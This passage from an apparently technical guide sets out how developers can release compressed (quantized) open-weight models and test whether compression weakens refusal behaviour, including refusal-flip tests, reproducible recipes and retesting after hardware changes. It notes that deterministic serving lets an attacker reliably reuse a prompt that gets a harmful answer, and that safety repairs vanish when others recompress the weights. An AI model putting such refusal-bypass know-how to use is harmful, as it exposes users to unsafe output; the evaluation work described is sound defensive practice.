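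2. Publish an official compressed version in each format that many users need. Otherwise they will choose among files from strangers. The sign of failure is that an unofficial file gets most of the downloads, which probably means the official ones are too large, too slow or in the wrong format.

3. Fix the recipe and publish it. It should name every choice that affects the weights, from the source file and software version to the calibration text and its random seed. Somebody else should then run it. If the second file has a different hash, either the recipe leaves something out or GPU rounding tipped a few weights to another level, and comparing the two files weight by weight will show which is more likely.

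4. Compare each compressed file with the original. The baseline is the original's flip rate against itself. In a deterministic mode on one machine this is zero, so every flip comes from the compressed file or the software needed to run it.

The refusal test should compare both models' complete answers to the same prompts, in every language the developer supports, with a separate label for broken text. It should include harmless requests, since a copy that refuses everything would pass a test with only harmful ones. The copy fails if many more answers switch from refusing to complying than the other way. Detecting a two-percentage-point fall in refusals takes about 1,600 prompts if 8% of answers switch in either direction. Kadadekar's wording screen can help decide which files to test first.

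5. Test again after any change of GPU, driver, serving program or template. The operator can keep a fixed set of prompts and answers and run it after each update. If the weights' hash is unchanged but the answers differ, the cause is somewhere in the hardware, software or settings. Outside auditors can watch a hosted endpoint for similar changes.

A change of date can cause a false alarm in step 5. Llama 3.2's chat template, for example, inserts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran a series of tests past midnight, up to 37.6% of the problems seemed to differ between GPUs for this reason alone. They used a fixed date for their published results. Storing each prompt's exact tokens would also catch this mistake.

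If an answer changes in step 5, the operator repeats the refusal test from step 4, which takes the most resources, because a changed answer doesn't prove that the model has got worse. A small change in the last digits of the logits may alter hundreds of answers without affecting how often the model refuses, while a wrong template could alter fewer answers and do real harm.

Deterministic serving makes these comparisons cleaner, but the tester still needs just as many prompts, because rerunning a prompt only gives the same answer.

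### What these controls can't do

Determinism makes a faulty copy repeat its fault. Suppose a compressed model scores refusing and answering a harmful request almost equally, and rounding puts answering slightly ahead. On an ordinary server, the model might still refuse in some runs. On a deterministic server with greedy decoding, it answers every time, as it does on every other such server with the same model file, routines and type of GPU. Engineers can reproduce and fix the fault more easily, but an attacker who finds the prompt can also reuse it reliably.

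A developer also can't stop other people from compressing open weights differently. Signing the official files lets users identify unofficial ones, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making or using them. Someone whose laptop can't hold the official 4-bit file will look for a 3-bit version, which somebody else will probably make if the developer hasn't.

The safety methods have the same limit. Q-resafe's repair exists only in the compressed file, so anyone who compresses the 16-bit release again gets a file without it. Critical weight protection and the contrastive loss likewise help only if whoever compresses the model uses them. A developer could release official files in more sizes, so that fewer sizes are left for others to make themselves, but each file would need its own refusal test.
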